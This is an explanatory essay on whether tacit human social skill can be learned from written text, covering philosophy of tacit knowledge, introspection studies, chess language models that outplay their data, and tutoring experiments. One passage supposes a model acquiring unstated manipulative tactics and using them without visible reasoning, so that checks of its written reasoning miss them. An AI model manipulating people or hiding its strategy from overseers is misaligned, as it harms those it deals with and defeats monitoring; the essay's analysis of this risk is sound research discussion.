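# Whether tacit human social know-how is recoverable from written text

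## Tacit social skill and how text might carry it

Tacit knowledge is skill that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. Much of people's skill at bargaining, refusing, persuading, placating and misleading appears to be tacit. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text. Some of that text describes social skill, as in negotiation manuals and etiquette guides, and a great deal of it records people dealing with one another in support chats, forum threads, game logs and transcripts. Philosophy, psychology and machine learning all bear on the question of how much of the skill a model could learn from these records, as opposed to the manuals.

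In an invented example of this skill, a woman offers a used bicycle for $400 over a messaging app. The buyer writes, "How long have you had it up for sale?" and then waits. Ten minutes later, she writes that she could take $350, though he has neither asked for a lower price nor criticized the bicycle. His question made her think that nobody else wants it, and his silence gave her time to dwell on that. If a friend asked how he got the discount, he might well answer that he was only curious and the seller was generous.

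The chat is a behavioral trace, a record of people exercising a skill. It contains the question, the new price and (if the app keeps timestamps) the ten-minute gap, but nothing about tactics. A manual that advises negotiators to ask a question and then keep quiet is an explicit description, which is text that states a rule, tactic or norm.

### Knowing how and being able to tell

The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension*, as infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* recounts, he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognize a familiar face in a crowd, for instance, but usually cannot say how. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, describes the structure Polanyi saw in such cases. A person attends from many small clues to the whole they make up, and loses sight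 of the whole when inspecting the clues one at a time. A buyer may sense that a seller is eager from the speed of her replies and an unnecessary apology. A later list of those clues would be incomplete, because the buyer never attended to them separately.

Two decades before Polanyi's book, Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) distinguished knowing facts from knowing how to do things. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who teaches a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because applying a maxim at the right moment is itself a skill. Further maxims about when to apply the first ones would also take skill to apply, and so on. Ryle concluded from this regress that knowing how cannot consist in knowing facts.

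Some philosophers, known as intellectualists, disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives their main reply to the regress, which is that people can use a fact without stopping to contemplate it, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob. On their view, knowing how to swim means knowing that a certain method is a way to swim, and grasping this fact in a "practical" manner. Critics answer that this "practical" grasp is know-how under another name. The question of learning from text can be addressed without settling this dispute, since both sides grant that a person can hear a true description of swimming and still be unable to swim.

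Ryle held that know-how shows itself in deeds, and his examples include making good jokes, behaving at funerals and persuading juries. Persuading a jury is done largely with words, so a transcript of a closing speech contains much of the performance itself, whereas a recipe for an omelette contains none of the cooking. Ryle also held that we can always explain, in principle, why a skilled performer tends to succeed. A skill that its owner cannot describe may still follow a pattern, which a learner could find with enough examples.

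### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins argues that the term "tacit knowledge" covers three different things. He came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. They succeeded only through contact with people who had already built one.

Much of what those scientists lacked was *relational* tacit knowledge, which stays unspoken for no deep reason. The expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realize what the learner needs to hear. *Somatic* tacit knowledge, such as the ability to balance on a bicycle, belongs to the body. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society. A description of Collins's 2010 book at Chicago Reference gives as examples the rules of language and the understanding that lets a cyclist ride in traffic. Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic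 knowledge explicit, piece by piece, but that no one can now foresee a way to do the same for collective knowledge.

The three usually occur together. A martial artist needs a trained body, but also needs to know the group's standard for a proper win, which hitting the opponent with a baseball bat would not meet. Bargaining is a similar mixture, and text conveys some parts of it better than others.

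Relational knowledge should survive well in written records. If a seller lowers her prices on Sunday evenings but never thinks to mention it, the log still shows the lower prices. Somatic knowledge is mostly lost, because a transcript leaves out tone of voice, glances and posture. Bargaining by text message requires little somatic knowledge, so chat logs are an easier case than face-to-face talk.

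Collective knowledge is the contested part. Collins holds that only people are knowers, because machines and animals do not share human social life. He and Thorne have also argued that much expert talk is never written down. But written exchanges are a large part of social life, and predicting them well requires tracking what counts as pushy or generous in a given setting. Claims about what machines cannot do also warrant caution. Collins once argued that computers would never drive through traffic to a destination, because that takes social knowledge, but as Lowney points out, self-driving cars now do it.

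Collins holds that a bodily skill can be explained once a machine can perform it, because engineers can state how the machine's parts work. Lowney objects that a neural network's intermediate layers combine their inputs in ways too complex for its programmers to explain. Language models are neural networks, so if Lowney is right, a model could learn a social skill from people who could not describe it, and the skill would remain undescribed.

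### How well people explain their own behavior

Polanyi and Ryle argued mainly from examples. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, brought together experiments on whether people can report what influenced them. In one of their own, 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

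Another of their experiments comes closer to social skill. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other. The teacher's looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same, but most students who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version got the causation backwards and reported that the accent and mannerisms had made them dislike the teacher.

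Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from common theories about what causes what, with little or no direct access to their own mental processes. In one result that fits this especially well, readers of an extract from a novel reported that certain graphic details had increased its emotional effect, although versions without those details moved readers just as much. People who had read the extract without the details predicted almost exactly the same mistaken effect. Both groups seem to have relied on the same beliefs about fiction.

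Explicit descriptions of social skill are limited by how well experts understand their own skill. A good negotiator who writes a manual may repeat what everybody believes about negotiation and leave out what works in practice. A transcript of the same person negotiating does not depend on their self-knowledge, so it is useful to compare experts' explanations with transcripts of them at work.

The evidence has limits. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that the factor under study was often only one of several causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment concerns what *caused* a decision, not the process of deciding, so it does not show that introspection about the process is untrustworthy. Newer experiments also found that people can report some things about their choices accurately.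 In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had participants make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then say how much each attribute had mattered. These reports matched the weights the researchers estimated from the choices, with average correlations between 0.57 and 0.86, and were more accurate than the judgments of observers who had seen the same choices. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes.

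Morris and colleagues studied choices whose attributes were already listed. A live conversation has no such list, and the relevant cue may be a pause or a turn of phrase that nobody has named. People's accounts are probably worse there, though neither set of experiments measured that directly.

### Next-token prediction and hidden variables

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In the first, the model learns by next-token prediction. Tokens may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks (Budding, 2025, *What Do Large Language Models Know?*). Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that the token that really came next receives a higher probability. The result is a base model. In the second stage, post-training, developers tune the base model on chosen examples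 and on human or automated feedback until it behaves like an assistant.

Nothing in the first stage mentions social skill. The case for thinking that a model might learn some anyway rests on hidden variables: things that shaped what a person wrote but are not in the text, such as their aim, their skill or their private information. Call the hidden variable *z*. The rules of probability then give

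p(next | context) = Σ_z p(next | z, context) · p(z | context)

The left side is the probability of the next piece of text given the text so far. The right side averages the probability of the next piece under each possible value of *z*, weighted by how likely that value is given the text so far. Accurate prediction therefore depends on evidence about the writer as well as about the words.

The bicycle sale can serve as a worked case, with invented numbers throughout. Suppose that half of all buyers are skilled and half unskilled. Faced with an opening offer, 60% of skilled buyers ask a question and wait, and 20% of unskilled buyers do the same. Once a buyer has made this move, Bayes' rule gives

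p(skilled | move) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%

Now suppose the seller refuses to go any lower, and 50% of skilled buyers then walk away, compared with 10% of unskilled ones, whatever they did earlier. Ignoring the opening move gives a 30% chance of a walkout, while using it gives 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 40%. The 40% figure is correct for buyers who opened with the question, so a model that outputs it will on average give more probability to what people actually wrote. The gain on one exchange is tiny, but training covers an enormous number of exchanges, and the same inference helps predict every later message from the same buyer.

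The formula holds for any correct set of probabilities, however a system arrives at them. A network might contain something that works as an estimate of the buyer's skill, or it might have learned to associate opening questions directly with walkouts. Training to predict text also gives a model no reason to learn distinctions that don't affect the text, such as the difference between a patient buyer and a distracted one who write the same messages at the same times.

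Training a model to predict text also rewards it for modeling clumsy people as accurately as skilled ones. A base model given the start of a bad negotiation should continue it badly. To learn which moves work, a model needs some sign of success. Some records include an outcome label, which shows how the exchange turned out, such as a win, a sale or a changed mind. These labels are imperfect evidence of skill, because a seller may have cut her price only because she was moving house that week. Labels based on people's own reports have the further problem that people may not notice their views have changed. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, a student working for the experimenters argued high school students out of their views on school busing. None of the high school students reported that the discussion had changed their position, and many remembered having held something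 like the new view all along.

### Tacit knowledge inside a model

The question of whether a network contains a working estimate of something like skill, or only many separate associations, resembles one philosophers had already asked about neural networks. Budding takes it up using the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. Davies wanted a middle ground between a system that stores a rule explicitly, as a database does, and one whose behavior merely happens to fit the rule.

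The central requirement is *causal systematicity*. A network that completes sentences about landmarks might memorize each sentence separately, in which case a separate process leads from each prompt about the Eiffel Tower to the answer "Paris". If it instead has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, one internal mechanism serves all of those prompts, and another serves the prompts about the Brandenburg Gate. Davies added two conditions: the inputs and outputs must have meanings, and inputs with related meanings must share some property that engages the common mechanism. He thought neural networks failed the second condition because they represent a word such as "coffee" a little differently in each context. Budding replies that the shared property need not be identical across inputs. Language models place words of similar meaning close together in a mathematical space, and this closeness can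 be enough to route them through the same processing.

Budding cites experiments by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They altered a small part of the network so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its answers to paraphrased prompts mostly changed too, while its answers about other things mostly did not, as expected if one mechanism had produced the answers to all the differently worded prompts about the tower's location. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to generalize or changed unrelated answers, and Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the method locates the mechanism.

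Polanyi calls knowledge tacit when the person who has it cannot tell all of it, whereas Davies calls it tacit because of how it is organized inside the system, whether or not the system can state it. GPT-J's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower stands was tacit in Davies's sense but not in Polanyi's, since the model could state the location by completing a sentence. People have also written that fact down many times. Budding's argument thus removes an objection in principle to tacit knowledge in language models, but it leaves open whether they acquire social skill that no one has described. It also suggests looking for a single mechanism that produces well-timed questions in a bicycle sale, a salary negotiation and a quarrel over rent, so that changing it would alter the model's behavior in all three.

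This possibility matters for AI safety because a model might acquire strategic habits that nobody described, such as holding back an answer to put someone under pressure, and use them without reasoning about them in words. Developers could then miss these habits when they check the model's written reasoning for signs of manipulation, and removing manipulation manuals from its training text might not prevent them.

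### Four tests, and the problem of explicit descriptions

Researchers test for recovered social skill in four ways. *Predicting* means forecasting what people will do. For example, the model sees the bicycle chat up to the seller's offer and estimates how likely the buyer is to reply with a question. *Judging* means rating what is appropriate, such as whether the question was fair or rude, and researchers compare the model's ratings with people's. In *performing*, the model does the bargaining and researchers measure the price it gets. In *stating*, the model explains how to bargain.

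Success on one test is weak evidence of success on the others. A model can forecast a blunder accurately without being able to avoid it. Ryle's weak chess player would do well at stating and fail at performing, while many tactful people would do the opposite. Success at stating needs careful interpretation because Nisbett and Wilson's subjects also gave fluent explanations, and they seem to have drawn on common theories that are also common in the text models learn from. Success at performing is similarly hard to interpret, because an assistant that bargains politely and well may have learned to do so from human feedback during post-training.

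The main difficulty with all four tests is that success alone does not show whether a model learned a tactic from explicit descriptions or from behavioral traces of people using it. Training text often contains both. For example, books on negotiation recommend asking a question and then staying silent. A model that does this in a test may have learned it from thousands of chats, from a chapter on the power of silence, or from both, getting the idea from the book and learning from the chats when it works.

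The evidence would be stronger if a model matched human behavior in details too fine for any manual, such as how the size of a concession varies with the wording of the request before it, or if it improved after further training on transcripts that contain no advice. Performing a skill without being able to state it is suggestive but weaker evidence, since a model may fail to report a rule that it did read. The most direct approach is to train a model only on traces of the skill, with no advice or commentary. This is hard to do with ordinary conversation because people comment on their own tactics as they talk, whereas the written record of a chess game can contain only the moves.

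## Chess records: skill learned from moves alone

Chess offers the cleanest test of learning from records of behavior alone, though it is not a social skill. In standard notation, a game might begin "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", meaning that both sides advance the pawn in front of the king and White then brings out a knight. The record lists every move this way but gives no reasons for them. Chess also has a measure of skill that conversation lacks. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 0.91 per game, counting a win as one and a draw as half (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016, *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*).

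A model trained on records of chess moves gets no written advice, but many of the players study books. Their moves reflect what they have read as well as what they could never put into words. Chess can therefore show that a model learns skill from moves without explicit descriptions, but not that all of the players' skill was tacit.

### Playing above the level of the data

The central result comes from *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained several language models of 50 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on games from Lichess, a free chess website. From a collection of about a billion games from 2023, they trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character in the text of a game, without being given the rules, a picture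 of the board or the players' ratings. The text included each game's result, but only after the moves, so a model did not have it when predicting a move.

Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms the best of the people who produced its training data. To measure playing strength, they had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess program whose levels they had first matched to Lichess ratings. A model lost a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, but the model capped at 1500 did not outperform the best players in its data.

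The effect depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most probable moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves in proportion to their learned probabilities. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move. The 1500-level play occurred at a temperature of 0.001.

A similar effect had already appeared in Maia, a set of chess models that imitate players of a given level. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, each version plays above the rating range it learned from, so facing the 1100 version is like facing "a committee of 1100-rated players".

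### How a vote can beat the best player

Suppose that *k* players produced the data, and that each is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. Write f_i(y | x) for the probability that player *i* chooses move *y* in position *x*. With unlimited data, next-token prediction leads the model to the average of the players:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ_i f_i(y | x)

Now give every move a score, such as the chance of winning that it leaves, and let R(f) be the average score of someone who plays according to f. Averaging the players' probabilities also averages their scores, so

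R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ_i R(f_i) ≤ max_i R(f_i)

Zhang and colleagues first prove that a model sampling faithfully from what it has learned cannot beat the best player in its data, because its performance is an average of the players' performances, which cannot exceed the best player's.

Lowering the temperature changes the distribution. In the usual form, a temperature τ turns each probability p(y) into

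p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ_y′ p(y′)^(1/τ)

As the temperature τ approaches 0, all the probability shifts to the most probable move. This is equivalent to a vote in which each player divides one ballot among the possible moves and the move with the largest total wins. Zhang and colleagues' second proposition is that sampling at a sufficiently low temperature beats the best player exactly when always playing the vote's winning move does.

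An invented example shows how that can happen. Three players face a position with one good move, and each finds it 40% of the time. Otherwise, each makes a different mistake: the first moves a knight, the second pushes a pawn and the third trades queens. On average, the good move has a probability of 40% and each mistake has 20%. A model that copies this average plays the good move 40% of the time, as the players do, but at a temperature near 0 it plays the good move every time. The gain comes from combining the players, because a model that had learned from only one of them would give that player's mistake a probability of 60% and play it every time at a low temperature.

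Now suppose all three players tend to make the same mistake, each pushing the pawn 60% of the time and playing the good move 40% of the time. Their average is also 60% to 40%, so the vote selects the mistake.

| Temperature | Good move played, different mistakes | Good move played, same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The vote can still find the good move when players share some mistakes. If each player wrongly pushes the pawn 35% of the time and makes a mistake of their own another 25% of the time, the good move still wins with 40%. The vote fails when any single mistake is more common than the good move.

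Zhang and colleagues also prove that a low enough temperature works in two simple cases. In one, a single player usually finds the best move but sometimes moves at random. In the other, each of several players is perfect in some positions and random in the rest. Random errors are spread over many moves, so even a little skill makes the best move the most common one.

To see where the improvement arises, the researchers took 100 games played by the model capped at 1000 and used Stockfish to compare the moves it chose at low temperature with moves it might have chosen at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from about 23% to 30%. The gains varied widely, exceeding five points in a small share of positions. The voting account predicts this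 pattern if weak players move sensibly most of the time but blunder in different ways.

### Why the third model failed

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the model capped at 1500 to a lack of diversity. They measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occur often in the data, mostly in the opening. Moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in the set that went up to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. A vote among 1500-rated players may therefore be unable to supply what they lack.

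The evidence comes from three data sets, and the measure covers few positions from the middle of the game. The results would also fit if networks of this size reach a limit near 1500, whatever they learn from. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 ended up at about the same strength, as expected if there is such a limit. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network of the same size on games with an average rating of 1690 and judged it weaker than that average. Training a larger network on the games of players up to 1500 would help to separate the two explanations.

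Shared mistakes are common among human players. Anderson and colleagues studied endgames with at most six pieces, which computers have solved completely, so we know whether a move throws away a win or a draw. In three-minute games between amateurs, the danger of the position predicted blunders better than the player's skill did. A rise of 20 percentage points in the share of legal moves that were blunders raised the error rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

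These results show that mistakes cluster in the same positions, but a vote can still pick the right move if players make different mistakes there. Human choices overlap heavily, though. In *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), the largest model trained to imitate people predicts the exact move a player chose 57.1% of the time, given the recent positions and both players' ratings. That figure includes shared good moves as well as shared bad ones.

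The theory of voting has dealt with this problem for a long time. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if voters judge independently and each is right more often than wrong, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Later work, which *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews, allowed the votes to depend on one another, and found that strong positive correlation can keep the majority from ever approaching certainty. *Odds Law* (2026) states the limit for a choice between right and wrong. Let *S* stand for everything the voters have in common, such as their training or the trap in front of them, and p(S) for each voter's chance of being right in those circumstances. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches

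P[ p(S) < 1/2 ]

Adding voters reduces the effect of errors that differ from person to person, but it cannot correct the result when the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The same work gives the effective number of voters as n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ measures how strongly the votes move together. With γ = 0.1, the result from a thousand voters is about as steady as the result from ten independent ones.

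Tests on language models show the same failure. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Voting among people can still work well. In 2025, more than 143,000 people drew a game against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, by voting on each move (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). The voters could also debate each move (Popular Science, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*), so a strong player could persuade the others, which is impossible when a model averages separate games.

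### The board and the player inside the network

The voting account explains how a model could choose well among the moves it has learned, but not how it could learn them from strings of characters. Few positions recur after the opening, so the model must apply what it has learned to new positions. To find out how, Karvonen examined the internals of two chess models trained on the text of 16 million Lichess games. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It was not repeating memorized games, since by the tenth turn none of 100 sampled games matched any in its training data.

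Karvonen used linear probes, simple classifiers that take the network's internal numbers as input and predict which piece, if any, stands on each square. A linear probe can only weight and add those numbers, and the board is not a simple sum of the characters in the text, so a successful probe indicates that the network has already done most of the computation needed to track the board. The best probe identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy. Probes on an untrained network reached 74.7%, partly because many squares are empty or seldom change.

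A second probe tested for player skill, a hidden variable because the models were never given the ratings. It used the network's state between turns 25 and 35 to classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was correct 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the untrained network. Excluding players between those ratings made the task easier. When Karvonen used a probe to predict the rating itself, the average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

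A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Karvonen also altered the network's internal numbers. When he erased a piece from its representation of the board but left the text unchanged, 92% of its moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with about 41% without the erasure. To alter the network's skill, Karvonen subtracted its average internal state in weak players' games from its average in strong players' games, and added the difference during play. From the normal starting position, this raised the larger model's score against Stockfish's lowest level only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the difference cut it to 11.9%.

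The effect was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves, where adding the skill difference raised the model's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players. The model probably inferred from the random opening that the players were weak, and so predicted weak moves. This is the same inference as in the bicycle example, and it means a model's ordinary output can understate what it has learned.

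Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, examined that possibility in Maia-2, which predicts human moves for whatever rating a user sets. Unlike Karvonen's models, it receives the board and the players' ratings directly. The researchers chose positions where Maia-2 blunders at a low rating and picks the best move at a high one, then probed it for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly varied with the rating, so the model represented threats even when the move it predicted failed to address them.

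Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a move, with a separate version for each concept. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained that layer only on the network's states at the highest rating setting, the share at the lowest ratings was still 80.0%. A layer trained for one concept did not help with others, so the retraining had not just improved the model's play in general. The model could already solve all the positions at some rating setting, and the concepts were all visible on the current board, so the finding may not extend to long-term plans. Within those limits, a model can imitate a weak player while retaining what it learned from strong ones.

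### Combining players and filling gaps

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways a model can surpass its sources. One is averaging out their errors, which the paper calls skill denoising, and the others are skill selection and skill generalization. The researchers tested all three using text about fictional people and places, generated from simulated experts who each had some of the facts right. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, a model trained on their text answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0.

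In skill selection, different experts are good at different things and mostly stick to them. The proof that a faithful copy cannot beat the best player assumed that every player is equally likely to have supplied each move, and selection drops that assumption. Suppose one player finds the best move in 80% of endgames but only 20% of middlegames, and another player does the reverse. If 90% of the endgame moves in the data come from the first and 90% of the middlegame moves from the second, a faithful copy finds the best move 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time in both phases. Each player manages only 50% across the two. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues give the condition as

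E[ (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x)) ] > 0

where r is an expert's expected score in situation *x* and g is the probability that a record of that situation comes from that expert. In words, the better expert in a situation must tend to be the one who supplied the example. Selection can work even when non-experts share a misconception, provided that they seldom write about the subject.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a chess system that combines models tuned to the games of individual grandmasters and learns which to rely on in each position. It played better than systems of the same design whose models were trained on games randomly shuffled across players, so keeping the players' styles apart evidently helped.

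Skill generalization concerns situations that no expert has covered. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required combining two facts from different experts. A model answered 34% of them correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which words occur together. The model's score rose above 60% when it could write out the intermediate step.

Marosi and Antal (2026) ran a stricter test on chess in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained models only on games in which nobody ever gives check, a direct attack on the king that the opponent must answer at once. When shown the first check of an unfamiliar game, these models ranked the player's actual reply first among the legal moves in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. The models' skill at choosing a good reply had carried over from other positions.

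The obligation to answer the check carried over much less well. In a related experiment, the text included replies to check, but the researchers did not train the model to predict them. The model put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normal model. Once the researchers restored the missing training, the model shifted a third of its probability away from such moves with less than 1% of the data an untrained network would need. Its ranking of the legal replies stayed the same. Marosi and Antal conclude that withholding examples of a skill delays learning it but does not prevent it, and that catching up takes less training as models improve. This suggests that developers who hope to keep a model from learning manipulation might do no better by removing transcripts of manipulation than by removing the manuals.

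### From move lists to conversations

Most social records lack several features of chess that make these results possible. A list of moves determines the whole position, and Karvonen's probes show that a network can reconstruct it. A chat about a used bicycle does not contain the lowest price the seller would accept, or the better offer the buyer may have from someone else. A model can infer such facts only if they affected the messages.

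Chess players also share the aim of winning, which gives the voting argument the single scale it needs for scoring every move. In a bicycle sale, one buyer wants the lowest price and another wants to ride home before dark. If 60% of buyers are in a hurry and accept the first offer, the most probable reply is to accept, which is poor bargaining for the other 40%. Earlier messages may reveal which kind of buyer is writing, but people often keep their aims to themselves. Records of the negotiation game Diplomacy often lack the players' aims too.

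A further difficulty is that people can word the same good conversational move in many ways, whereas chess players record the same move in the same characters. Suppose that out of 100 buyers, 60 ask a well-timed question, each in different words, and 15 write "What's your lowest price?" The stock phrase is the most common message, although most buyers did something more skillful. A model generates text a piece at a time, so its output would not match these counts exactly, but a low temperature can still favor common phrasing over good judgment. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers on a reading-comprehension test. Those questions have fixed correct answers, much as chess positions often have a best move, but there is usually no single correct way to reply tactfully.

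Chess records also come with clear results, and an engine can grade every move. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) shows the value of such grades. It describes a chess model of 210 million parameters that reached 1837 on Stockfish's scale after learning from players rated 1800 and above. Further training on players rated 2200 and above raised this only to 1890. The paper also cites a model of 270 million parameters that learned from Stockfish's evaluations of moves and reached 2895 on Lichess. Neither model searched ahead during play. The two ratings are on different scales, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of about a thousand points. Strong players calculate many moves ahead, and the record preserves only the move they chose, so even in chess much of the skill may be missing from the record.

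Outcome labels offer a partial substitute for such grades. Zhang and colleagues cite Decision Transformer, an earlier system that learned from sequences of actions and how well each one turned out. A user could then ask for a better result than any in the training data. The same method could use negotiation transcripts that include the final price, but many chat logs end before anyone says whether the item was sold.

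## Tutors and support agents: what they do and what they can explain

In the 1980s, engineers tried to give computers human expertise by interviewing experts. The resulting "expert systems" contained hundreds or thousands of if–then rules. These systems helped to diagnose diseases and recommend loans but had limited commercial success, according to Brynjolfsson and Li's *The Economics of Generative AI* (2024). One reason may be that the experts, like Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, could not report everything that guided them.

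A model that learns from what experts do, instead of what they say about it, might avoid this problem. Researchers have tried this idea in math tutoring and customer support. In tutoring, they compared teachers' explanations of how they correct students' mistakes with their actual corrections. In support, they studied a tool that learned from agents' chats labeled with outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the customer's problem.

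### Teachers' rules and teachers' replies

The tutoring data come from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which uses 700 exchanges from an online service that tutors first- to fifth-grade pupils, mostly by text. Each exchange ends with a pupil's mistake and the novice tutor's reply. The researchers paid experienced math teachers to write the replies they would have sent. In one exchange, a pupil answers that Mike has ten cookies left after starting with four and eating three. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point. The experienced teacher also praised the attempt, but suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

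Wang and colleagues also wanted the teachers' own account of how they choose a reply. They used cognitive task analysis, which draws out experts' decisions through observation and interviews. Two teachers rewrote novices' replies, about 20 at a time, and met regularly with a researcher to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. The resulting account has three steps, each with a list of options. The teacher infers the type of error, such as a guess or a careless slip, then chooses a strategy, such as a hint or a worked example, and identifies the intention behind it, such as diagnosing the mistake or motivating the pupil. Two more teachers confirmed that they could work this way.

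Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used this material to compare what experts say they do with what they actually do. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 320 of the exchanges with both the novice's and the expert's reply, and asked it to set out the expert teachers' thinking as a series of steps. A typical result had eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement. The researchers compared these steps with the teachers' three-step account and with advice that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any transcripts. They also tested advice that the model wrote after reading the transcripts but limited to three steps, like the teachers' account. GPT-4o's training data end about two weeks before Wang and colleagues released their paper, so the model could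 not have learned the teachers' account from that paper.

The first study tested whether the advice improved a model's replies. GPT-4o responded to the pupils' mistakes in 122 new exchanges, ten times with each kind of advice and ten times with none. It then scored every reply from 0 to 10 on how useful, how caring and how human it was, and the researchers averaged the scores over the ten rounds.

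The second study tested whether the advice helped people. Cho and colleagues recruited online participants with no experience tutoring math, and 456 remained after exclusions. All of them saw three example expert replies, and every group but one also received one kind of advice. Each participant then replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers subtracted each score from the score of the expert's reply to the same mistake.

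| Guidance | Model's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Model's advice, written without transcripts | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Teachers' own account | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Model's advice from transcripts, limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Model's advice from transcripts, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

In the first study, the unrestricted transcript-derived advice scored 0.25 points higher than the teachers' account and 0.28 higher than the advice written without transcripts. In the second, novices given the transcript-derived advice scored about as well as the experts, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.78 to 0.61. The teachers' account closed roughly half the gap between novices and experts. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model recovered know-how that the teachers had but could not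 fully put into words, as Polanyi would have expected.

### What the transcripts added

Advice that GPT-4o generated without transcripts accounts for 0.43 of the 0.72-point gain in the first study, or about 60%. In both studies, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the teachers' account. GPT-4o's training data presumably included many teaching guides and many conversations between teachers and pupils, so it may have supplied both explicit descriptions and behavioral traces.

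The transcripts contributed even less when Cho and colleagues repeated the first study with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transcript-derived advice still beat the teachers' account, but it was no longer significantly better than advice written without transcripts. The newer models' training data extends into early 2025, so it may include the tutoring paper and its public data. With Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model, transcript-derived advice did worse than the teachers' account.

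With GPT-4o, the transcripts mostly added warmth. In the first study, transcript-derived advice scored 0.45 points higher on caring than the teachers' account, but the 0.17-point difference on usefulness was not statistically significant. Among the novices, it scored 0.82 points higher on caring, again with no significant difference on usefulness.

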